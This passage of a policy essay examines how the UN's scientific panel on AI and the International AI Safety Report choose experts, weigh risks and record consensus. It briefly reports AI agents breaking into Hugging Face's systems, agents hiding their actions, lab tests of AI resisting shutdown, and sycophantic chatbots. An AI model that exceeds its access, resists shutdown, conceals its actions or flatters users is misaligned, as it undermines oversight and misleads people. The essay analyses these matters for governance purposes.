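Iran asked the Assembly to ensure that the "voice of developing countries" is heard and that they benefit from impartial scientific guidance. Six months earlier, according to Rahimi-Midani, it had said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". These positions are hard to reconcile, because experts under government control are less able to give impartial guidance. Iran's positions also go well beyond the "due consideration" that developing countries secured for state nominations. Heidari, the panel's Iranian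 member, works at an American university, and the biographies and debate do not show whether Iran nominated her.

Researchers and campaigners tend to ask for changes that go beyond a panel's membership. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that rich countries and their companies set the terms of AI governance and sideline other countries' priorities. They want more money for research and education as well as what they call meaningful participation. In a joint statement published by the Association for Progressive Communications in July 2026, two coalitions of civil society groups called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and respect for the planet's limits. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, fears that the UN's enthusiasm for spreading AI will make poorer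 countries more dependent on Northern companies, so more seats for the South would not by themselves satisfy him.

Okolo and Raji also give an example of what regional expertise can contribute. Dozens of experts from across Africa informed the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. It groups risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts systems by level of risk. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. A panel without African members could still cite the strategy, but might not think to ask why it emphasizes e-waste and water supplies so strongly.

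### Can an expatriate represent a country?

A critic could say that counting the UN Panel's members by nationality overstates how well it represents the Global South. Orji holds a Canada Research Chair and Bissyandé has a grant from the European Research Council, so Northern institutions pay for at least part of their work. Scientists who have spent years abroad may also lose touch with how people at home use AI, and come to share their colleagues' view of which questions matter.

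All 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN's position is that none of them represents a country. According to its FAQ, the panel "does not represent any single country or group of countries". This answers the complaint that a Senegalese professor at Princeton is a poor delegate for Senegal, because members do not serve as delegates.

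But this reply alone would give the UN no reason to count members' nationalities. The same FAQ promises "historically underrepresented regions" a meaningful voice in the evidence, which is consistent with the reply only if "voice" means something other than speaking for a government. The most sensible meaning is that members bring knowledge of a region and concern for it, and an expatriate may have both. Bissyandé, for instance, co-founded an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo in Burkina Faso, which is better evidence of a continuing connection than his nationality.

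Living abroad can be an advantage. Expatriates can compare two settings, and those from authoritarian countries may be freer to criticise their governments than colleagues who stayed. Okolo and Raji work in the United States, and one of them is a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate in Illinois. Where they live is a weak reason to dismiss what they write about African legislation.

Excluding expatriates would also punish people for leaving places that could not employ them. Okolo and Raji describe a brain drain in which companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources. They cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research (presumably researchers) moves abroad. The figure is global, so it does not show how many leave the Global South.

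The present panel's weakness is its high proportion of expatriates among African members. One or two among the eight would be unremarkable, but there are four, and only three of the eight clearly work in Africa. Those three work in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, and no biography clearly places a member in any of the continent's other 51 UN member states. Expatriates can satisfy a government that wants one of its nationals on the panel, but they cannot fully replace people who see every week how a ministry or hospital uses AI.

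The same ambiguity applies to the co-chairs, because the resolution requires one "from a developing country" without specifying whether this refers to nationality or workplace. Ressa qualifies by nationality, and her work at Rappler gives her a strong claim to qualify by workplace too. A future co-chair might qualify by nationality alone. The UN could settle the matter by publishing counts of applicants and members by both nationality and workplace, as Tandon did for the IPCC's authors, and by giving some weight to workplace when it next fills seats.

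### Unpaid work, travel, language and computing

Selectors can choose only from applicants. The UN received applications from more than 140 countries, so up to about 50 member states may have had no applicant. It has not published the totals by country, and nobody has surveyed the people who decided not to apply, so the evidence on their reasons is indirect.

Members are unpaid, and the United Nations resolution requires candidates to commit to substantial participation in meetings, drafting and reviewing. A professor whose university regards this as part of the job can serve for three years, but a lecturer with a heavy teaching load, or a consultant who loses a day's income for each meeting, may not be able to. Experts in rich countries can face the same problem, but a low salary makes it worse.

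Travel adds to the cost. The panel first met online in March 2026 and in person in Madrid in April, according to its United Nations home page. Its reports go to a global dialogue that alternates between Geneva and New York. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025), a study of bias in AI images, describes visa and travel arrangements for conferences in the Global North as expensive and complicated for researchers from the South. It recommends that organisers stop requiring people to attend in person to publish. A UN invitation may help with a visa, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a week away from work.

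Resolution 79/325 encourages donors to offer travel support to people from developing countries. The wording is unchanged from a draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June. The resolution doesn't create a fund or entitle any member to travel support. It also doesn't specify whether a Nigerian who lives in Canada counts as being from a developing country.

When Secretary-General Guterres presented the 40 names, a South African journalist asked how an organisation that was running out of money would support the panel. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest, according to the United Nations transcript. The panel's list of donors gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much has been spent on travel. The participation of members from poorer countries would be more secure if the UN paid for their travel from its regular budget, or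 from a fund that donors had paid into in advance.

In July 2026 the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. An official in Lima or Amman who reads only Spanish or Arabic could learn the conclusions but not check the evidence. Okolo and Raji point out that many of the leading AI degree courses are in English, so language also helps determine who becomes an expert.

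Representation also matters for the content of the panel's work. The panel's brief on capacity-building reports that AI works much less well in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A panel member who speaks such a language could notice failures that an English-speaking tester would miss.

Limited access to computing is a barrier mainly before a panel is chosen. A researcher who cannot afford to run experiments on large models will have fewer publications to show a selector looking for "outstanding expertise", even though panel members don't need a supercomputer to assess published research. Okolo and Raji add that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, which is a more basic obstacle.

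They attribute the shortage of experts largely to weak education, poor infrastructure and emigration, all of which take decades to change. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write about the narrower field of auditing, think capacity appears once somebody pays for it. They note that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but allocates less than 0.5% of that to oversight and governance.

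Both accounts could be right about different kinds of expertise. No grant can quickly produce a university department able to train frontier models, but someone who already knows how a country's hospitals or welfare offices work could learn much faster to evaluate the AI those institutions use. A panel on AI risk needs that knowledge too. Paying members from poorer countries for their time, or paying their universities to cover their teaching, would be a cheap way to get more of it.

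## Whether the choice of experts decides which risks are assessed

The arguments over disciplines, employers and nationality would matter much less if any competent group of experts would write roughly the same report. People who think the choice matters usually argue that experts' backgrounds shape which risks they take most seriously, that those priorities shape what a report covers, and that the coverage shapes what governments do. Any of these steps could fail. Panel members might have strong priorities but work to someone else's outline, or they might write a lopsided report that no government acts on.

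### From background to priorities

Field's survey of AI researchers allows a rough comparison between the effect of an employer and the effect of a school of thought. His average answers, on a five-point scale, to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated fit groups of 55 academics, 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. Answers to this statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of the gap between academics and industry is about

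1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

The gap is only 0.30, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.70, more than three times its standard error, and is much harder to dismiss as chance, even with so few people.

Industry respondents also weren't consistently more dismissive of safety concerns than the other groups. They were the least inclined to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86, against 2.29 for academics and 2.14 for safety researchers), but the most inclined to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Overall, working on AI safety predicted respondents' answers much better than working for a company did.

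Field asked only about advanced AI, so his results can't show how people would rank loss of control against, say, harm to children. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. The experts rated how severe each risk would be over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

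The experts expected that, if governments continued their existing practices, the most severe harm would come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With practical safeguards in place, they still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing one: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

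That list would not fully satisfy either of the two schools described earlier, because it includes both dangers that safety researchers emphasise and others that people worried about inequality or the environment would put first. Saeri and colleagues counted either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, so two experts could have given the same rating while imagining very different events.

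The main rankings pool all 272 experts, so they don't show whether lawyers and engineers disagreed. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, which could be used to check this if it records each expert's field. Many of the paper's listed authors took part as experts, and the list includes six of the 33 writers of the 2026 Safety Report and one member of the UN Panel, Aleksandra Korolova. If the survey and the two reports turn out to stress the same risks, this is partly because some of the same people contributed.

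The survey also shows that the people who write the questions can affect the result. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems but left the answers out of their main chart. Their severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. With a different scale, the same experts' answers might have been included in the chart.

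Neither survey shows whether experts' backgrounds cause their priorities. Someone may become a safety researcher because they already fear losing control of AI. This hardly matters when choosing a panel, since appointing safety researchers brings their priorities onto it either way. The bigger gap is that neither survey's results compare sociologists, economists and computer scientists, although the dispute about disciplinary balance depends on that comparison.

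### What the two reports cover

The UN Panel's preliminary report appeared five months after the 2026 Safety Report, and the two divide their pages very differently. The page counts in the table come from the reports' contents lists and layout. Those for the UN report are approximate because its sections often start mid-page.

| Subject | 2026 Safety Report | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
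| Loss of control | 8 pages | A little over a page on AI agents, and short passages elsewhere |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | A box of more than a page, and short passages |
| Biological and chemical risks | 7 pages | A few sentences |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 pages | Much of a three-page section on rights, information and democracy, and more than a page elsewhere |
| Human autonomy | 7 pages | Part of a two-page section on culture, autonomy and child safety |
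| Reliability | 5 pages | A one-page box on fluency and factual accuracy, and short passages |
| Labour market | 5 pages | Part of a page and a half on the economy |
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 pages | Short passages |
| Children's rights and safety | No section of its own | Parts of two sections |
| Environment | No section of its own | One paragraph and an entry in a list of evidence gaps |
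| Benefits in science, health, education and farming | No section of its own | About three pages |

Bengio and colleagues spend 51 pages on these risks, about half of them on malicious use. The main text of the United Nations report is only 39 pages long, so a short passage there doesn't necessarily mean that the members thought a subject unimportant. The order of subjects is more informative. The part of the executive summary on risk begins with harms that people already suffer, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users. It then covers possible catastrophes and, finally, the concentration of wealth and power.

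The number of seats each field holds is a poor guide to the UN report's contents. Most members work in computing, and the longest of the seven sections on particular domains, at four pages out of 18, covers AI science. Only four of the 40 members work mainly in the social sciences, humanities, law or journalism, yet the sections on rights, information, culture and children take up about five pages, or 28% of the total. Some of the computer scientists also study these subjects. A single specialist can also put a subject on the agenda if nobody objects, as Livingstone, who works on children, may have done.

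### Mandate, chair, evidence and events

The mandate explains much of the difference between the reports. The UN Panel has to assess opportunities as well as risks, so its pages on farming and schools reveal little about its members' preferences. The Panel is also not allowed to cover military AI, and in its report the members treat malicious uses of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate where these concern the military.

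The mandate does not fully explain why they wrote so little about biological risk, however, because they could still examine what terrorists or lone criminals might do. They wrote that AI is gradually lowering the expertise such people need, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues wrote seven pages on biological and chemical risks. They report, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Both groups had access to the same literature, so the available evidence can't explain the difference either.

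Bengio led both reports, so his leadership could explain what they have in common more easily than why they differ. The UN Panel adopted the idea of an "evidence dilemma", citing the Safety Report, and also cites that report on companies' control of safety testing and on the weakness of existing governance. With a different co-chair, the Panel might have relied on the Safety Report less.

The two editions of the Safety Report offer a better comparison, because Bengio chaired both. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects as separate concerns when they narrowed the scope for 2026. Subjects can therefore disappear without a change of chair. But the report's original rules give the Chair the final say on scope, so one expert may still have decided what to leave out. Bengio says he consulted extensively before making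 the change, but he doesn't say who wanted it.

Events also affect which risks a panel assesses. In July, the UN Panel's members listed subjects for future briefs, such as the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and AI in courts and financial markets. Loss of control was not on the list, though they left room for pressing issues. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the break-in became the subject of the first brief. The members would probably not have taken up loss of control then without it. Still, they decided how to interpret the break-in, and a panel of economists might have written mainly about who should pay for the damage.

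Governments may gain more influence over which subjects the panel covers. The members wrote that they will take account of the global dialogue's outcomes and are ready to take on new tasks from member states. If states begin to assign subjects, the choice of experts will have less effect on what the panel covers and more on how it handles each subject.

Individual members' influence is easiest to see in the report's citations. The one-page box on why fluent text is not always true uses a figure adapted from an article co-written by panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. The claim that more than 1,000 languages are ready for AI but remain unserved comes from a paper co-written by another member, Anna Korhonen. Tuka Alhanai led a third paper that the panel cites on language. The members are respected specialists, so some of these citations would probably appear in any good report. But people in a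 hurry also tend to use research they already know, and Maria Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

On this evidence, the mandate and decisions about scope had the most influence on which subjects appeared. Members' own work had more influence on their examples, sources and concepts.

### Three criticisms of the UN report

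Three articles in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 criticised the preliminary report as biased, though they did not all allege the same bias.

#### Too much about catastrophe

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They say this matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They complain that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, so readers can't tell whether its priorities came from considered judgement or from the choice of members.

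They are right about frontier AI. The first finding in the United Nations report is that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and the UN's web page for the report presents much the same point as its "central warning". The report's longest domain section includes charts of rising test scores, investment and revenue.

The complaint is weaker on existing harms. The members devote sections to disinformation, human rights and children, and boxes to a teenager's death, deepfakes in elections and dangerous mistranslations in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. They use the word "catastrophic" only twice before the references and never mention human extinction. They cover environmental harm thinly, in one paragraph plus the entry on evidence gaps, but they also cover biological risk thinly.

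The members name seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the effects of AI on individuals and society. They leave out loss of control, even though much of their evidence for it comes from laboratories. This omission gives Tucker and colleagues some support. The seven areas are only examples, but a reader could reasonably ask why they don't include the most disputed risk in the field.

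Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of dwelling on the failings of untested rules and neglecting laws that already operate. The members do call existing instruments fragmented and insufficient, and they mention neither the Council of Europe's AI convention nor China's binding rules on algorithms. But they also write, "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them." This is close to what their critics wanted, though it comes at the end of a section and the members don't develop it.

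#### Too eager for adoption

McNeil argues that the UN treats the global spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and that the panel's assumptions fit this view. In his view, the panel's members see the exclusion of poorer countries from the AI economy as the problem, so they do not ask whether those countries would be better off depending less on it.

The best support for his view is a diagram that traces the path from AI technology to economic results and lists costs, uncertainty and "resistance" as barriers to adoption. A ministry that rejects a system after careful study, or a union that opposes one, would count as an obstacle in this diagram. The members don't discuss when refusing AI might be the sensible choice for a country as a whole.

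But the members advise against particular uses. They want safeguards to stop clinicians from inadvertently using general-purpose chatbots for diagnosis. They also write that AI is not ready for high-stakes work in a language until people have adapted and tested it for that language. In one experiment they describe, nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI help. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but worse when tested later. The members use this to argue that access to AI alone does not produce learning.

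McNeil also mistakenly describes a global AI fund as the panel's own proposal. The members attribute it to the Secretary-General and say only that it "may help". His larger complaint is that they recommend no reforms to redistribute control over computing power. The members aren't allowed to prescribe policy, but they don't keep strictly to that rule. They write that investment in neglected languages is needed, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Their silence on breaking up concentrated markets therefore looks more like a choice than a result of the rule.

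McNeil traces the enthusiasm for adoption to UN documents going back to 2019, long before the panel was appointed. If he is right, the bias comes from the institution, and a new group of 40 people with the same mandate and secretariat might well reproduce it.

#### Developers missing from the definition

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions of an AI system. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design but not to human objectives. The UN Panel's members wrote in 2026 that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned neither design nor objectives.

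He has the wording right, and it matters because governments may copy a UN definition into law. A regulator who starts from the idea that a system learns and acts may look first at the system, and only later at the company that chose its training data. Elsewhere, for example, the United Nations report says that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which likewise leaves out the companies that trained the chatbots and profit from longer conversations.

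But the members do discuss developers in the rest of the text. They point out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. They call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and identify design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm from systems of influence. Salvaggio himself quotes that last point and considers it sensible. His criticism holds for the definition and some loose phrasing, but the members do not erase human responsibility from the report as a whole.

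Salvaggio links the definition to Bengio, whose warnings about existential risk concern systems that act in ways their designers don't expect. Both the timing and Bengio's own remarks count against this explanation. The OECD had dropped the human objectives almost two years before the General Assembly created the panel, and at the launch Bengio said that AI "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under society's rules and incentives. The definition more likely comes from ordinary usage in machine learning, where people say that a model "learns from experience". If so, the panel's large majority from computing explains it better than the views of one co-chair do.

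The critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Tucker and colleagues see too much alarm and McNeil sees too much enthusiasm, while Salvaggio argues that the two are similar because both exaggerate the power of the technology. Criticism from several sides does not show that the panel found the right balance, since a report can overstate what AI will do for farmers and also say too little about pollution. But the disagreement makes it hard to attribute the report's faults to a single group of members.

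### The brief and the remarks of 21 September

If employment determined what members say, company employees would play down the risks of AI, and Bengio, who founded a non-profit to build safer AI, would stress them. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, and several members spoke at an event in New York.

According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, loss of control in the brief means that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The members concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can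 reliably control AI agents, particularly as agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do.

The members separate what has happened from what might happen later. They do not predict a severe loss of control, but they also do not treat uncertainty about the future as a reason to expect that AI will stay controllable. The press release is less restrained and includes the claim that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling".

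At the event, both co-chairs and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind criticised alarmist language. According to The Straits Times, Ressa complained that people discuss AI risk as if either killer robots are coming or the risk hardly matters, and she warned against turning the subject into an ideology. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still disagree about.

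Employment therefore did not predict who would object to apocalyptic language. This is a weak test, because only three of the 40 members were quoted and all three were talking about tone. Barral and Bengio could agree that apocalyptic language is unhelpful and still give very different odds that humans will lose control of AI. The members had also just published a document together, which gave them a reason to sound united. The brief is no better evidence of individual members' views, since readers can't see who drafted or resisted each sentence.

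What members emphasise seems to depend more on their specialism than on their employer. In the press release, Bengio stressed misaligned goals and how companies train agents. Qinghua Lu, whose field is AI engineering, said that "we are not starting from zero", and pointed to incident reporting and layered safeguards in aviation and medicine. At the July launch, Ressa had spoken mostly about lies and the collapse of shared facts, which she has fought as a journalist, while Bengio had talked about the lack of technical guarantees. Each pair was discussing the same document. A few quotations prove little, and press officers may ask people to speak about what they know best, but the pattern fits Field's finding that the kind of work people do on AI matters more than whether a company pays them.

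A stronger test would compare what members wrote before they had to agree. If the panel published each member's initial ranking of risks along with their field and type of employer, even if it withheld their names, outsiders could see whether the company scientists ranked them differently from the professors.

### From chapters to policy

There is good evidence that governments have received these reports, but very little that they have changed policy because of them. The UN Panel's members presented their findings a few days before the first global dialogue in Geneva, and the United Nations expects their next annual report to inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Ressa said that the "prescribing" would happen when states met. This describes how the report is supposed to work, but doesn't show that any delegation changed its position.

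Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a public session on 20 February at which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed the new edition of the Safety Report. Most of the other speakers named in the summary had helped to produce the report. Bengio chaired it, Lee Tiedrich and Alondra Nelson were senior advisers, and Beaumont's institute provides part of the secretariat. The session is therefore poor evidence of wider influence, though Teo's presence shows that at least one minister paid attention to the report.

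A panel's priorities can also reach governments through news coverage, because voters and officials who will never read a 39-page report may read a summary of it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a Reuters list of nine points from the UN report. Two concerned control over AI systems or deceptive behaviour by them. Most of the others dealt with matters such as uneven adoption, the American and Chinese share of computing power, languages, sexual abuse material and the spread of persuasive falsehoods. Readers of this list would not have come away thinking only about catastrophe.

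Governments also act without waiting for a panel. Tucker and colleagues fear that the UN report could push states towards reckless interventions, and cite a June 2026 US order that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days, but that order came before the report. At the report's launch on 1 July, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, since the United States had let the two models return the night before. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

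So far, the Safety Report has most clearly influenced other assessments. The UN Panel's members cite it repeatedly, and Saeri and colleagues mention it in the opening lines of their survey. It could later influence governments through these assessments, because officials who find the same idea in several documents may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

Evidence that a report affected policy would be a decision that a government would probably not have made without it. A citation in a law would be some evidence, though officials often cite reports to justify what they had already decided. Comparing subjects would be more convincing. The Safety Report gives far more space to biological and chemical risks, and the UN report gives more to children. Researchers could check whether governments that rely mainly on one report later acted more on the subjects it covers, allowing for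 what those governments were already planning. It is too early for that comparison because the UN report is only three months old.

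## How a panel combines and reports differing judgements

Members of a panel influence governments mainly through the text they publish together, so the effect of choosing one expert over another depends on how the panel combines its members' views. Suppose three members estimate what percentage of cyberattacks will involve AI agents in a given year, and their answers are 30, 50 and 76. If the panel publishes the average, the report gives 52. If the chair decides, the figure could be 76, and replacing the two members who gave lower estimates would not change it. If every member has to accept the sentence, the report may give only "at least 30".

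### When averaging helps

The simplest mathematical argument for diverse groups is about averages. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out the identity behind it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. The identity holds for any set of numbers. The table shows the calculation for three groups when the true value is 50.

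| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 30, 50, 76 | 52 | 358.7 | 354.7 | 4 |
| 50, 70, 90 | 70 | 666.7 | 266.7 | 400 |

The individual estimates in the first group are more accurate than those in the second, as measured by average squared error. But they are all too high, so averaging them hardly reduces the error. In the second group, one estimate is far too low and another far too high, so averaging almost cancels the two errors.

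The third group shows that spread alone does not make a group's average more accurate. Its variance is 100 times that of the first group, yet its average is further from the truth, because nobody's estimate is low enough to offset the two high ones. This is a counterexample to the social scientist Scott Page's claim, in a lecture quoted by Romaniega, that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members think alike.

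Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average cannot exceed the members' average squared error. It can still exceed the best member's squared error, as in the second group, where one person had the answer exactly right.

People choosing a panel can see how much candidates' estimates differ, but not how wrong they are, because nobody yet knows the true values. A panel from 37 countries could still hold similar views if its members all learned the same assumptions. Adding someone with a more extreme version of those views would increase the variance, but it would make the average less accurate if the panel already erred in that direction.

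### Does diversity trump ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that people in their model take turns improving a solution until nobody can find a better one.

Romaniega illustrates this with an example that has four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and three people who can each make certain improvements.

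| | Starting from 25 | Starting from 50 | Starting from 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Reaches 50 | Stuck | Reaches 100 |
| Second person | Stuck | Reaches 75 | Stuck |
| Third person | Reaches 50 | Stuck | Stuck |

If all four starting points are equally likely, the first person averages 75 points alone and each of the others averages 68.75. But a team of copies of the first person gets stuck at 50. If the first and second people work together, they can go from 25 to 50, then to 75 and then to 100. The second person scores lower alone but adds more to the team than another copy of the first person would.

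Hong and Page summarised their theorem as "diversity trumps ability". Under its assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a pool of problem solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". According to Romaniega, she used examples to show how little their theorem proves, identified an assumption they had not stated, and questioned their computer simulations. Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer focused on the simulations in their replies. Singer rejected Thompson's argument that the groups succeeded because their members were chosen at random, and argued that diversity explained their success.

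Romaniega thinks the replies miss a deeper problem, that the theorem's assumptions almost guarantee its conclusion. In the model, nobody makes a solution worse, and someone in the pool can improve any solution short of the best. A large enough random group will also probably include the best performer. The theorem therefore comes close to comparing the best performer and helpers with the best performer and copies of himself.

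Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which the able group outperforms the diverse one. His theorem is no more neutral than the original, because he assumes that the diverse group, but not the able group, contains someone who makes one solution worse. He accepts that diversity matters in decision-making but objects to using the original theorem as proof.

Other research suggests when diversity helps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that people who search in different ways explore more possibilities and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, whereas people who all excel at one task tend to approach it in similar ways. This advantage depends on the problem having many tempting dead ends and many ways to search for a solution. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier findings that diversity matters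 more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

AI panels have to make estimates, such as how many jobs AI will displace, and check technical claims, such as whether a safeguard works. Variety among members should help with the estimates, while the checks depend more on technical skill.

### Why a negotiated text is not an average

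Neither the identity nor the theorem describes how a panel drafts a report. Averaging requires numbers on a common scale, so a panel can't average "AI agents are tools" and "AI agents may escape human control". Even when members have numbers, they hear one another's views before agreeing on a text. If the people who would have said 30 defer to a confident colleague who says 76, the panel's errors no longer cancel out.

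Hong and Page also assume that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better, but panel members often disagree about this. One may think that removing an alarming sentence improves a draft, and another that restoring it does, so the draft could cycle between the two versions. Romaniega's rival model allows for such a loop, and the group stops when it reaches one.

When two panel members disagree and a deadline is approaching, the easiest solution is often a vaguer sentence that both can accept, such as "this may pose challenges for oversight". A minister learns less from that sentence than from either of the ones the members wanted.

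### What "broad consensus" covers

The UN Panel's preliminary report says in a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It adds that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The panel took most of its disclaimer, including the apparent mistake, from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but replaced "majority" consensus with "broad" consensus. A majority of 40 people is at least 21, while "broad" has no definite meaning, so the disclaimer gives little information about how this panel reached agreement.

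Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smooths over disagreement. They misquote its disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member rejects something in the report, whereas the actual wording would be true even if all 40 members agreed with every line.

Their main complaint holds despite the misquotation. The panel describes its mandate as documenting "scientific consensus and disagreements", and 40 experts from so many fields and countries must disagree about some of the findings. If the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disliked the report's definition of AI, or a machine-learning specialist thought the passage on loss of control too strong, the disclaimer would cover both objections without telling readers which passage to treat with caution.

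The panel lists areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, but this differs from reporting disagreement, because experts can also disagree about what plentiful evidence means. They disagree, for example, about how to interpret laboratory tests in which AI systems resist being shut down.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish what counts as consensus, how it treats minority positions and what it does when members disagree. Doing so would have almost no downside. They also ask for meeting summaries and records of deliberation, which are riskier to publish because a member who works for a company or a state institution may speak less freely if an employer can read the minutes.

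### Dissent on the record

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel can ask for their dissent to appear in the Safety Report. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first, Seoighe said the general tone was "excessively negative". He worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and how regulation could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before companies build and deploy AI systems, and called the lack of such an explanation "a significant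 omission".

Both notes concern tone and coverage, which a reader can judge without being an expert, and neither disputes a particular finding. They may not be Seoighe's opinions alone, since he described his role as connecting the report with Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

The number of recorded dissents is a poor measure of how much a group disagrees. Only one of the 32 nominees recorded a dissent, but the conclusion of the same report reads, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some nominees may have been satisfied that the text described both sides of a dispute, and others may have preferred not to criticise colleagues in public. The writers could not use the dissent procedure.

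Recording dissent did not get Seoighe everything he asked for. The 2026 edition has a section on influence and manipulation, but Bengio and colleagues leave broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments. The edition's contents list has no section for differing views. The UK government still described recording dissent as an option in July 2025, so perhaps nobody wanted to do so, or any dissent went into a footnote.

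The UK government rules require the Safety Report to say where and why experts outside the group disagree. The interim report does this for fairness. Some researchers argue that no general-purpose AI system can be completely fair, because mathematical results suggest that it cannot meet every definition of fairness at once. Others reply that developers can satisfy several definitions well enough in practice. The report gives the reasons for each view but not how many experts hold it.

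Morse and colleagues wanted their proposed expert committee to adopt a norm of including "all credible positions" in its annual report. They thought this would help the experts agree on a single text and show readers how uncertain the subject was. But somebody would have to decide which positions were credible. A range that included both Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and LeCun's estimate of effectively zero would be almost useless to a minister, while excluding either would mean taking a side in the dispute the committee meant to describe.

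### Ranges, scenarios and confidence terms

A panel can also report how answers differ between groups. Bengio and colleagues do this with a pilot study of whether AI research could speed up enough to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general, gave 8%. Reporting only the average of the two, 14%, would have hidden this difference.

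The study also gives a clue to why the groups differ. The estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%. If so, the groups disagree mostly about whether AI will become that capable, and much less about what would follow. A panel that knows this can look for evidence about how capable AI will become.

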